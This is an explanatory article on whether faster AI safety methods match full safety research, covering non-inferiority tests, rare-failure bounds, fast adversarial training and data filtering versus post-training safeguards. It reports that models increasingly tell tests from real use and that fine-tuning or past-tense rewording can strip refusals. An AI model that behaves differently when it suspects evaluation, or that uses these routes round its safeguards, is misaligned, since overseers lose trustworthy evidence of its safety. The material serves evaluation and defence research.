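# Whether faster safety methods can match the assurance of full safety research

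## What counts as a shortcut, and how to tell whether it matches the full method

AI safety research investigates how an AI system could do harm and how to make that harm less likely. Thorough research can take months or years, so developers and researchers keep looking for faster methods, such as a cheaper training method, an automated grader or a shorter test before release. The question is whether these methods give people as good a reason to trust the system as the slower ones would. It is pressing in 2026 because testing has become harder while the time for it stays short. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. It also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates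 models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### The stages of safety research and five ways to shorten them

Suppose a developer wants to be sure that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, will not delete a customer's database. The developer first defines which deletions count as hazards and how much damage they would do. Researchers then develop a method to prevent them, perhaps extra training or a filter that blocks certain commands. They test the method on ordinary tasks, then adversarially, with people or programs trying to provoke a deletion. They also check it on the real system,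 with the tools, permissions and users the product will have. After release, someone watches for deletions that got through. In practice the order is looser, because a late failure sends the work back to an earlier stage.

A shortcut is any method that omits, replaces, automates or compresses one of these stages. The full method is the slower or more expensive procedure it is compared with. Some shortcuts may be just as good as the full method. But the full method has flaws too, so a shortcut that matches it provides only as much assurance as the full method does.

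The crudest shortcut is to skip a stage, which need not be a test. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety arguments for the most advanced AI models mostly start once the model exists, and so omit earlier decisions about design and training. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout development, and that a bird-strike test is one step among many. A developer who skips a stage can offer compensating evidence, which is extra evidence to cover what the stage would have shown, such as results from closer monitoring after release.

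Other shortcuts replace a stage with a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for the property one cares about. A popular proxy for a chatbot's safety is the share of harmful requests it refuses. Business Standard described how this proxy can mislead in a November 2026 report on a paper by the AI company Anthropic. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well, yet a person in despair may need an empathetic answer and directions to human help.

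Automation keeps a stage of the full method but removes people from it, usually by using an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such judges may overlook harmful content and favour long answers and models from their own company. When Anthropic tested how well a model judges proposals for safety research, the model's judgments matched those of experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agree with one another. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) sets out the conditions an automated scorer should meet before anyone relies on it. Its scores should reflect a known safety difference, vary mainly with the model under test and hardly at all with the choice of judge, and remain stable when the testers run everything again.

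Stages can also run in parallel. Some developers now evaluate a model throughout its development as well as at the end, so they find weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. This saves time only if the early results still apply to the final version, because the model may have changed since those tests.

Reusing evidence from an earlier system raises the same difficulty. An appendix to Anthropic's early 2026 risk report cites Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with past models as evidence against deception that would undermine the company's evaluations. Statisticians have defended the general practice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information, including earlier knowledge, for events that could happen but have not yet appeared in the data. The value of the old evidence depends on how similar the two systems are, and someone has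 to establish that similarity too.

### Same average, same worst case, same confidence

People who call a shortcut "as good as" the full method may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the two methods leave about the same share of failures on average over some set of tests. A claim about the worst case is harder to support. Suppose that two filters each stop 99% of harmful requests in a test. The first misses requests at random, while the second misses every request phrased in the past tense, a rewording that Bengio and colleagues report has defeated real safety training. The averages are identical, but an attacker who discovers the trick gets past the second filter every time.

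Average scores can hide failures even when nobody is attacking the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt 100 times on each model with the settings unchanged and found failures in every model, which suggests that testing each prompt once understates the risk. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the expected number of failures in use may differ tenfold between models with similar benchmark scores.

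The claim of equal confidence is about the evidence, not the system itself. Suppose two laboratories release the same model, one after 300 trials without a failure and the other after 30,000. The model's average and worst-case behavior is the same for both, but the laboratory with 30,000 trials has much better grounds for its decision. Engineers call this assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

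In safety-critical industries, engineers present assurance in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". Running the best available tests is a process, and a developer still has to show that the results support that outcome. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence in the case as a separate question, which depends on whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its supporting claims are, and which doubts remain. A shortcut may therefore produce a safe system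 and still fall short of the full method because nobody can show that the system is safe.

### Measurements that could show a match

**Non-inferiority.** Medicine has a procedure for testing the claim about averages, the non-inferiority trial. It tests whether a treatment that is cheaper, shorter or easier to take is not much worse than the standard one. Before seeing any data, the investigators fix a non-inferiority margin, m, which is the largest loss against the standard treatment that would still count as matching it. For a safety shortcut, they would estimate the difference in failure rates, d (shortcut minus full method), with a confidence interval. The shortcut passes if the upper end of that interval is below m.

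The CAP-IT trial tested a shortcut in this sense, using lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses the trial as a benchmark for its own choice of margin. The trial's margin was 8 percentage points, and the observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the investigators could conclude non-inferiority.

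This puts the burden of proof on the shortcut. An ordinary significance test assumes two methods are equal and looks for evidence against that, so a study that is small and noisy enough will "find no difference" between almost any pair. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) both warn against reading that result as equivalence. The second paper adds that even a successful non-inferiority test is a decision with a controlled error rate, not a proof. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses non-inferiority to define a good shortcut. A method has an efficiency gain over another if its outcome is non-inferior and it demonstrably uses less of some resource, such as human reviews or computing time.

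A lot then depends on the margin, and *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* reports no consensus in medicine on how to set one. Only half of the articles reviewed in *Non-Inferiority Trials* justified the size of their margin. The same review cites an earlier finding that margins frequently exceed the entire benefit seen in cardiovascular trials, in which case a drug with none of that benefit could pass. Safety research has a similar problem. With a margin of two percentage points, a shortcut that raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% can pass, although it makes failures ten times as common. Losses can also accumulate if a developer compares each new shortcut only with the previous one.

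**Held-out and adaptive tests.** A fair margin is of little use if the method was tuned to the test. A held-out test plays no part in developing or choosing the method, so a good score on it cannot come from such tuning. That protection fails when test questions leak into a model's training data. A held-out test may also miss the same problems as the development tests, especially if the same people wrote both.

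An adaptive test is one whose designer knows the safeguard and tries to find where it fails. The usual form is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Stronger attacks matter most for testing shortcuts that rely on weak ones. For example, one fast way of training image classifiers to resist tampering failed against stronger attacks. But a red team that finds no flaws has not shown that none exist. Bengio and colleagues note that teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they play and which tools they have. A comparison between a shortcut and a full method should hold these factors constant.

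**Durability after further training.** Developers and their customers often train a model further after the safety work is finished, so a durability test repeats the safety measurements after that training. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models, or trained them further on selected examples, to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of the more reliable models, so a durability test using only those benchmarks would have missed the damage. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced, because anyone can retrain them and remove the safeguards. Nobody can test every kind of later training, so a pass covers only the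 kinds and amounts tried. Bad behaviour can also be durable. In experiments, models trained to give false information kept doing so despite safety measures.

**Transfer to the production system.** Researchers take most of these measurements on a stand-in for the product, such as a smaller model or a simulated environment. They can test whether the results transfer by predicting how a model will behave after release and then checking the prediction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predictions from simulated use with real use for three OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 92% of the cases where a comparison was possible, and did better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For smaller changes, the advantage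 largely disappeared. The simulation had a lower error than the difficult prompts in two of five categories, and than assuming the previous model's rate in three of nine.

The comparison with real use comes too late for the release in question, though it can inform the next one. It is also less reassuring if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic used a simulation to replay a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at concerning rates, and in every case they first stated that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

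**A bound on rare failures.** Some failures are so rare that none turns up in testing, and then the two methods have identical records and there is nothing to compare. A clean record still carries information. Suppose that the system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the record leaves plausible at the 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

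(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

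If a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures over ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses would take 30 million clean trials, which is why methods such as importance sampling are appealing. They make failures artificially common in testing and correct for it afterwards.

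The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The stated 95% also no longer holds if a developer repairs each failure and restarts the count, because each restart gives another chance at a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound on the chance that the next session brings a kind of failure not seen before. It holds at all points of the testing at once, so developers can keep checking their results and stop as soon as the bound is low enough. An LLM judge can supply some of the failure labels if the developer checks enough of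 them against the truth. The basic version requires sessions drawn independently from real use, and an extension allows for known differences from real use. The bound does not measure how bad the new kinds of failure would be.

A low success rate per attempt may also give little assurance if the system can try again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with k steps, where an agent passes each step with a small probability p and has B attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is about B × pᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent failed all ten tests of each step. At 97.5% confidence, these results support a bound of 1% on the chance of completion for up to 169 attempts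 if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if they erase none. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in deployment than it was in the test, which the test does not check.

If a shortcut produces probabilities, we can also check whether they are calibrated, meaning that statements made with 95% confidence turn out right about 95% of the time. Estimates for very rare failures are awkward to score because some standard scores become infinite when an estimate is exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which is sensible when a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm.

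Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gives every system the historical average rate may be well calibrated but unable to tell which one is dangerous. Checking calibration also takes many predictions with known outcomes. Developers can collect these for everyday misbehaviour but have almost none for catastrophic failures, so their confidence about those failures has to come from the rest of the safety case.

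## Training image classifiers to resist tampering in minutes instead of days

Counting failures is a poor way to compare safety methods when failures are catastrophic and rare, but it works much better for image classifiers, because an attacker can make even a well-defended one fail on about half of its test images. The attacker uses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives a wrong answer. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) gives the example of a model that mistakes a stop sign for a sign to go straight ahead.

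The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier throughout its training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. This is slow because every batch of images needs a new attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, claimed that an attack that needs far less computation works just as well, and reported training a classifier in 12 minutes, compared with more than three days for the published full method. Other researchers have since retested the claim with better-tuned versions of the full method, stronger attacks and other sets of images.

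### The full method and the cheaper attack

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. An attacker tries to maximise the classifier's error, and the developer tries to minimise the error that the attacker can cause:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its correct label. θ is the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. ε caps the change to each colour value. Researchers often set ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this lets the attacker change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

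Finding the worst possible change exactly is impractical for all but tiny networks, so developers approximate it. The full method uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps:

1. Start with no change to the image, or with a random change inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells the attacker for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
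3. Move every value a small distance α in the harmful direction.
4. Cut back any change that has gone past the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times, then update the weights using the altered images.

PGD training needs another gradient for each of its N steps, so it typically takes about N times as long as ordinary training. PGD-7 uses seven steps.

The cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. In its original form it starts from the unaltered image and moves every colour value by the full limit. Wong and colleagues changed the start:

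1. Give every colour value a random change between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient once.
3. Move every value a distance α in the harmful direction and cut back anything past the limit.
4. Update the weights using the altered images.

This requires two gradient computations per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, so a pass through the training data takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes.

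The idea for the random start came from another shortcut, "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses each gradient both to alter the images and to update the weights. It repeats this several times on the same batch and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. Its steps are as crude as FGSM's, yet the resulting classifiers withstood PGD attacks. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training starts each attack from the changes made to the previous batch instead of from zero. They suspected that any nonzero start would work.

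### As effective as which version of the full method?

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. "Speed-ups" are two general techniques for faster training: a schedule that raises and then lowers the size of the weight updates, and lower-precision arithmetic. All the FGSM rows use them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a PGD attack.

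| Training method | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 0.00% | 12 |
| "Free", as published | 46.33% | 785 |
| "Free" with speed-ups | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD-7, as published | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| PGD-7 with speed-ups | 50.69% | 69 |

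Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is "as effective as" PGD training. This is true against the published PGD-7 figure, with FGSM at 46.06% and PGD-7 at 45.80%. But the published figure came from a different network and a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no restarts, while the new tests used 50 steps and ten random restarts. The weaker attack favours the published figure, but the effect of the different network is harder to allow for. In the last row of the table, where both methods use the same network and face the same attack, PGD-7 is ahead by 4.6 points.

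Most of the reduction from days to minutes was also available to the full method, PGD. The speed-ups and the change of network cut PGD-7's training time from 4,966 minutes to 69, a factor of about 72. Replacing PGD with FGSM cut it from 69 minutes to 12, a factor of less than six. When Wong and colleagues measured only the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy, PGD took 17 minutes and FGSM took 6.

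Their best evidence for equal protection comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, they checked whether any permitted change to an image could fool the classifier. With changes limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 96.8% of images were safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. This is much stronger evidence than surviving an attack, because a better attack cannot overturn it. The calculation was too large to carry out for the limit of 0.3 used in training, or for CIFAR-10.

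On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, they compared FGSM only with free training, which is itself a shortcut. With a limit of 2/255, FGSM reached 43.43% in 12 hours and free training reached 43.28% in 52 hours. With a limit of 4/255, FGSM was 0.9 points behind. Neither result measures how far the two methods fall short of PGD.

### A worked non-inferiority test

We can put the CIFAR-10 figures through the non-inferiority test from medicine. The test set has 10,000 images. Suppose the researchers had set the margin m at 2 percentage points. For the like-for-like comparison, the difference in failure rates under attack is:

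d = 53.94% − 49.31% = 4.63 points

If the two classifiers' results are independent, the standard error of that difference is:

SE = √[(0.5394 × 0.4606 + 0.4931 × 0.5069) / 10,000] ≈ 0.71 points

The 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 × SE, runs from 3.2 to 6.0 points. The shortcut fails because the upper end is above the 2-point margin. The lower end is also above 2, so on this calculation the loss exceeds the margin, and more test images probably wouldn't change the result.

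Compared with the published PGD-7 figure, the difference d is −0.26 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 1.1. The same classifier now passes with the same non-inferiority margin. A reader who sees only the word "non-inferior" cannot tell which comparison was used.

The independence assumption is wrong here, though it probably does the shortcut no harm. Both classifiers were tested on the same 10,000 images rather than on separate random samples, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test accounts for this by using the images on which the two classifiers disagree. If they disagreed on 15% of the images, for example, the interval would narrow to between 3.9 and 5.4 points. That test needs the result for every image, but only totals were published.

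More seriously, the interval reflects only the choice of test images. Training is also partly random, so a second run produces a different classifier. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained classifiers with more than twenty methods under the same conditions, three times per method. The robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' method averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that average extends about 13 points in each direction. A developer can narrow it only by training more classifiers, which uses up some of the time the shortcut saved.

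### How the cheap attack hides the failure

Two FGSM rows in the table show a robust accuracy of zero. Both classifiers still labelled about 85% of ordinary images correctly, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under a PGD attack suddenly falls to zero while accuracy under the FGSM attack rises. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which PGD accuracy collapsed within a single pass through the data as FGSM accuracy approached 100%.

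The step sizes suggest a reason. From a zero start, FGSM generally changes each colour value by exactly 8, up or down. A step of 16 has the same effect even after a random start. For example, a starting change of −6 becomes 10, which the attack cuts back to 8. With a step of 10, it becomes only 4, so training also includes intermediate changes. Wong and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on the extremes learns to resist only the extremes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined how the classifier divides up the space of images after a collapse, and found that small FGSM changes fooled it more effectively than the full-sized ones used in training.

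Testing on new images does not reveal the problem. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that accuracy under FGSM jumps on test images as well as training images, because the classifier has overfitted to the attack rather than the images. A useful held-out test therefore needs an attack not used in training.

Even an attack with several steps may be too weak to reveal that a classifier has lost its robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a collapse in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. Under a three-step attack, the collapsed classifier's accuracy was 86%.

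Wong and colleagues' own remedy is to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data. If accuracy under this attack drops suddenly, training stops and the developer keeps the classifier from before the drop. The check takes very little computation, and it raised the two failed versions' accuracy under attack from zero to 38.86% and 40.38%. They were still worse than a successful run, because training ended so early that their accuracy on ordinary images was only about 71%.

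### Fixes, and the time they take

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, objected that the claim of equal performance rested on the original PGD figures, which researchers had since improved. When they gave PGD training a better schedule and stopped it at its best point, it reached 51.74%, against 46.14% for the fast method, which widened the gap to 5.6 points. The fast method could not catch up by training for longer, because all 25 attempts to train it for 100 passes collapsed before the 70th pass.

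Li and colleagues also found out why some runs appear to avoid collapse. They tested a successful run every ten batches and saw that it had collapsed too, but recovered within a few batches. Earlier researchers had missed this because they usually tested only once per pass through the training data. Li and colleagues therefore checked accuracy under PGD every 20 batches and switched briefly to PGD training whenever it dropped by more than ten points. This raised robust accuracy to 48.43% and took 28 minutes, compared with 166 for PGD training alone.

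The paper's best result came from using the faster attack for the first 70 passes and PGD for fewer than ten at the end. The reasoning is that a weak attack is enough while the classifier is still easy to fool. This hybrid reached 53.09% in 41 minutes, slightly better than full PGD training and in a quarter of the time, and it would easily pass the non-inferiority test above. The first phase worked best with a smaller limit of 4/255. Giving PGD training the same easier start raised its result only to 52.14%, so the easier start does not explain the whole advantage. On the larger Tiny ImageNet collection, the hybrid's lead was only 0.2 points.

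Other fixes change the fast attack itself, or add a term to the loss that penalises early signs of collapse. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, object that some of these fixes use up much of the time saved. One of them, GradAlign, penalises the classifier when the gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. They report that GradAlign is five times slower than ordinary training, and that a method that tests several points along the attack's path is about four times slower. Xie and colleagues add that some fixes take as long as PGD training.

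The objection holds for GradAlign. In the benchmark, Pan and Yao measured almost ten hours of training for it on Tiny ImageNet, compared with just under eight for PGD. But it does not apply to every fix. Huang and colleagues found that images with large gradients are the most likely to cause a collapse, so they use smaller steps for those images. This adds negligible computation because the attack has already computed the gradients.

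Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, as an early sign of collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the model losing features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a model's answers.

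Pan attributes the collapse to the weights. He moved step by step from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. On this account, training does not correct the drift because the drift barely changes the loss. These explanations may be compatible, but Pan writes that nobody can yet predict a collapse. Developers who move a fast method to a new task therefore have to test it again.

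### Whether the gap has closed

By 2026 the average gap on the standard benchmarks had become small. Pan and Yao test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds of training. The best fast method, NuAT, reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds, and LIET, another fast method, reached 49.99% in 2,605. Under the same independence assumption as before, both fast methods would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin but fail one with a one-point margin.

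Pan and Yao go further and claim that well-designed fast methods can "match or surpass" PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they surpass only a plain version of PGD training, which reached 44.33%. The fast methods in the benchmark average their weights during training, and PGD training reaches 50.49% when it does the same. No fast method in the benchmark beats that version on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. LIET beats it on Tiny ImageNet by 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so a replication by another group would be valuable, and their published code makes one easier.

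A good result on one set of images may not carry over to another. NuAT, the best fast method on CIFAR-10, scored 14.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for PGD training, and 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 19.77%. LIET stayed within about half a percentage point of PGD training on all three datasets. A developer who chose a method from the CIFAR-10 results alone might have picked NuAT.

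The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. LIET beats PGD training by 1.8 points under a 50-step PGD attack but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. PGD was the strong attack that exposed the failures of 2020, but AutoAttack is now the stricter test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast method that scores 51.31% under the 50-step attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a method called ELLE averaged 47.19% under the 50-step attack and 32.46% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, which suggests that one of the three had almost no real robustness.

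The gap also shrinks when the classifier was pretrained on other images. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) adapted such classifiers to new tasks and found that FGSM lowered robust accuracy by less than one point on average. AutoAttack tests on two of the datasets showed a similar pattern.

Pan's own method comes closest to matching PGD training when training starts from scratch. It keeps a running average of the weights and tests the classifier after each pass with a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 images held back from training. If accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.45%, against 50.49% for PGD training, and it took about half the time. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, its robust accuracy was slightly higher than PGD training's.

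The result depends heavily on the eight-point threshold. In one run, a threshold of ten triggered the reset one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final robust accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan chose eight after seeing that healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points and that every recorded collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. Nobody knows whether the same gap exists for other networks and images. The method also needed different settings for each set of images. The underlying method reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 when one term of the loss kept its CIFAR-10 setting.

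The method deserves less confidence than its average suggests. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. But Pan points out that four clean runs are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%, the value of p at which (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05. The check can also miss a collapse. In one run of the underlying method, accuracy under the ten-step attack stayed high on the held-back images while robustness on the test images disappeared. Pan knows of no measurement on the held-back images that would have caught this.

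## Adding safety after a language model is trained, or building it into the training data

Fast adversarial training reduces the computation needed for training. Developers of language models more often leave the main stage of training, called pretraining, unchanged and add safety afterwards. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with far less data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or for "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge the model already has. Both methods work on any finished model and are quick enough that researchers have begun to automate them.

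The slower method is to change the pretraining data. A developer can filter out hazardous text so that the model never learns from it, or add text describing the behaviour they want. A developer who already has a finished model generally has to repeat the training from the start.

### Why a late fix can leave the knowledge in place

Refusal training may change little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed this for models that are now several generations old. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When Qi and colleagues made each of its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1% without any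 change to the model itself.

The versions of the model with and without safety training assigned sharply different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but differed much less on later tokens. So once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version was about as likely to continue it as the version without safety training.

The training process explains why. People who write example refusals almost always refuse from the first word, rather than starting to help and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would lower its score, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. Further training can easily remove such a safeguard. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, six updates to its weights raised the share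 of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Post-training can improve safety beyond the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, safety training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. But the model may still have harmful knowledge and could use it if later training weakened the suppression.

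Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, but it has also proved fragile. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published safeguards have done far worse under adaptive tests by outsiders than in their authors' own tests.

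### Filtering hazardous text out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned hazardous biology would be harder to misuse after further training. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying mainly how they filtered the data.

The filter had two stages. The first searched for 6,178 keywords that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous topics. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these and stayed in the data without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model classified the rest. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more keywords, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Much of that text was probably harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught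 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. Building and running the two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless itself but serves as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered model 35%, while guessing would score 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored 36% and 24%. The filtered model's average on four general tests was only half a point lower than the unfiltered model's.

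The comparison also included two late fixes, both applied to the unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, which retrains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. The other added training against deliberate disturbances of the model's internal activity. Before any tampering, the late fixes did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering did slightly better in the other format. From these results alone, researchers could have concluded that the late fixes were as good as filtering.

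The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged. This second result may matter more to ordinary developers, because a customer could remove circuit breaking unintentionally through harmless training.

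Ten thousand steps is still a low barrier in absolute terms. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000, although nobody knows how closely the effort spent on such text correlates with the damage it can do.

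Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model's help. They also see an advantage for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, because the developer could give sensitive material only to trusted users.

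*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says filtering is durable because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. This is true, but an attacker can still teach the capability from scratch. The 10,000-step result shows this is slow for a model of this size with the training settings O'Brien and colleagues tried. Their models were also far behind the best of their time and had no chat training.

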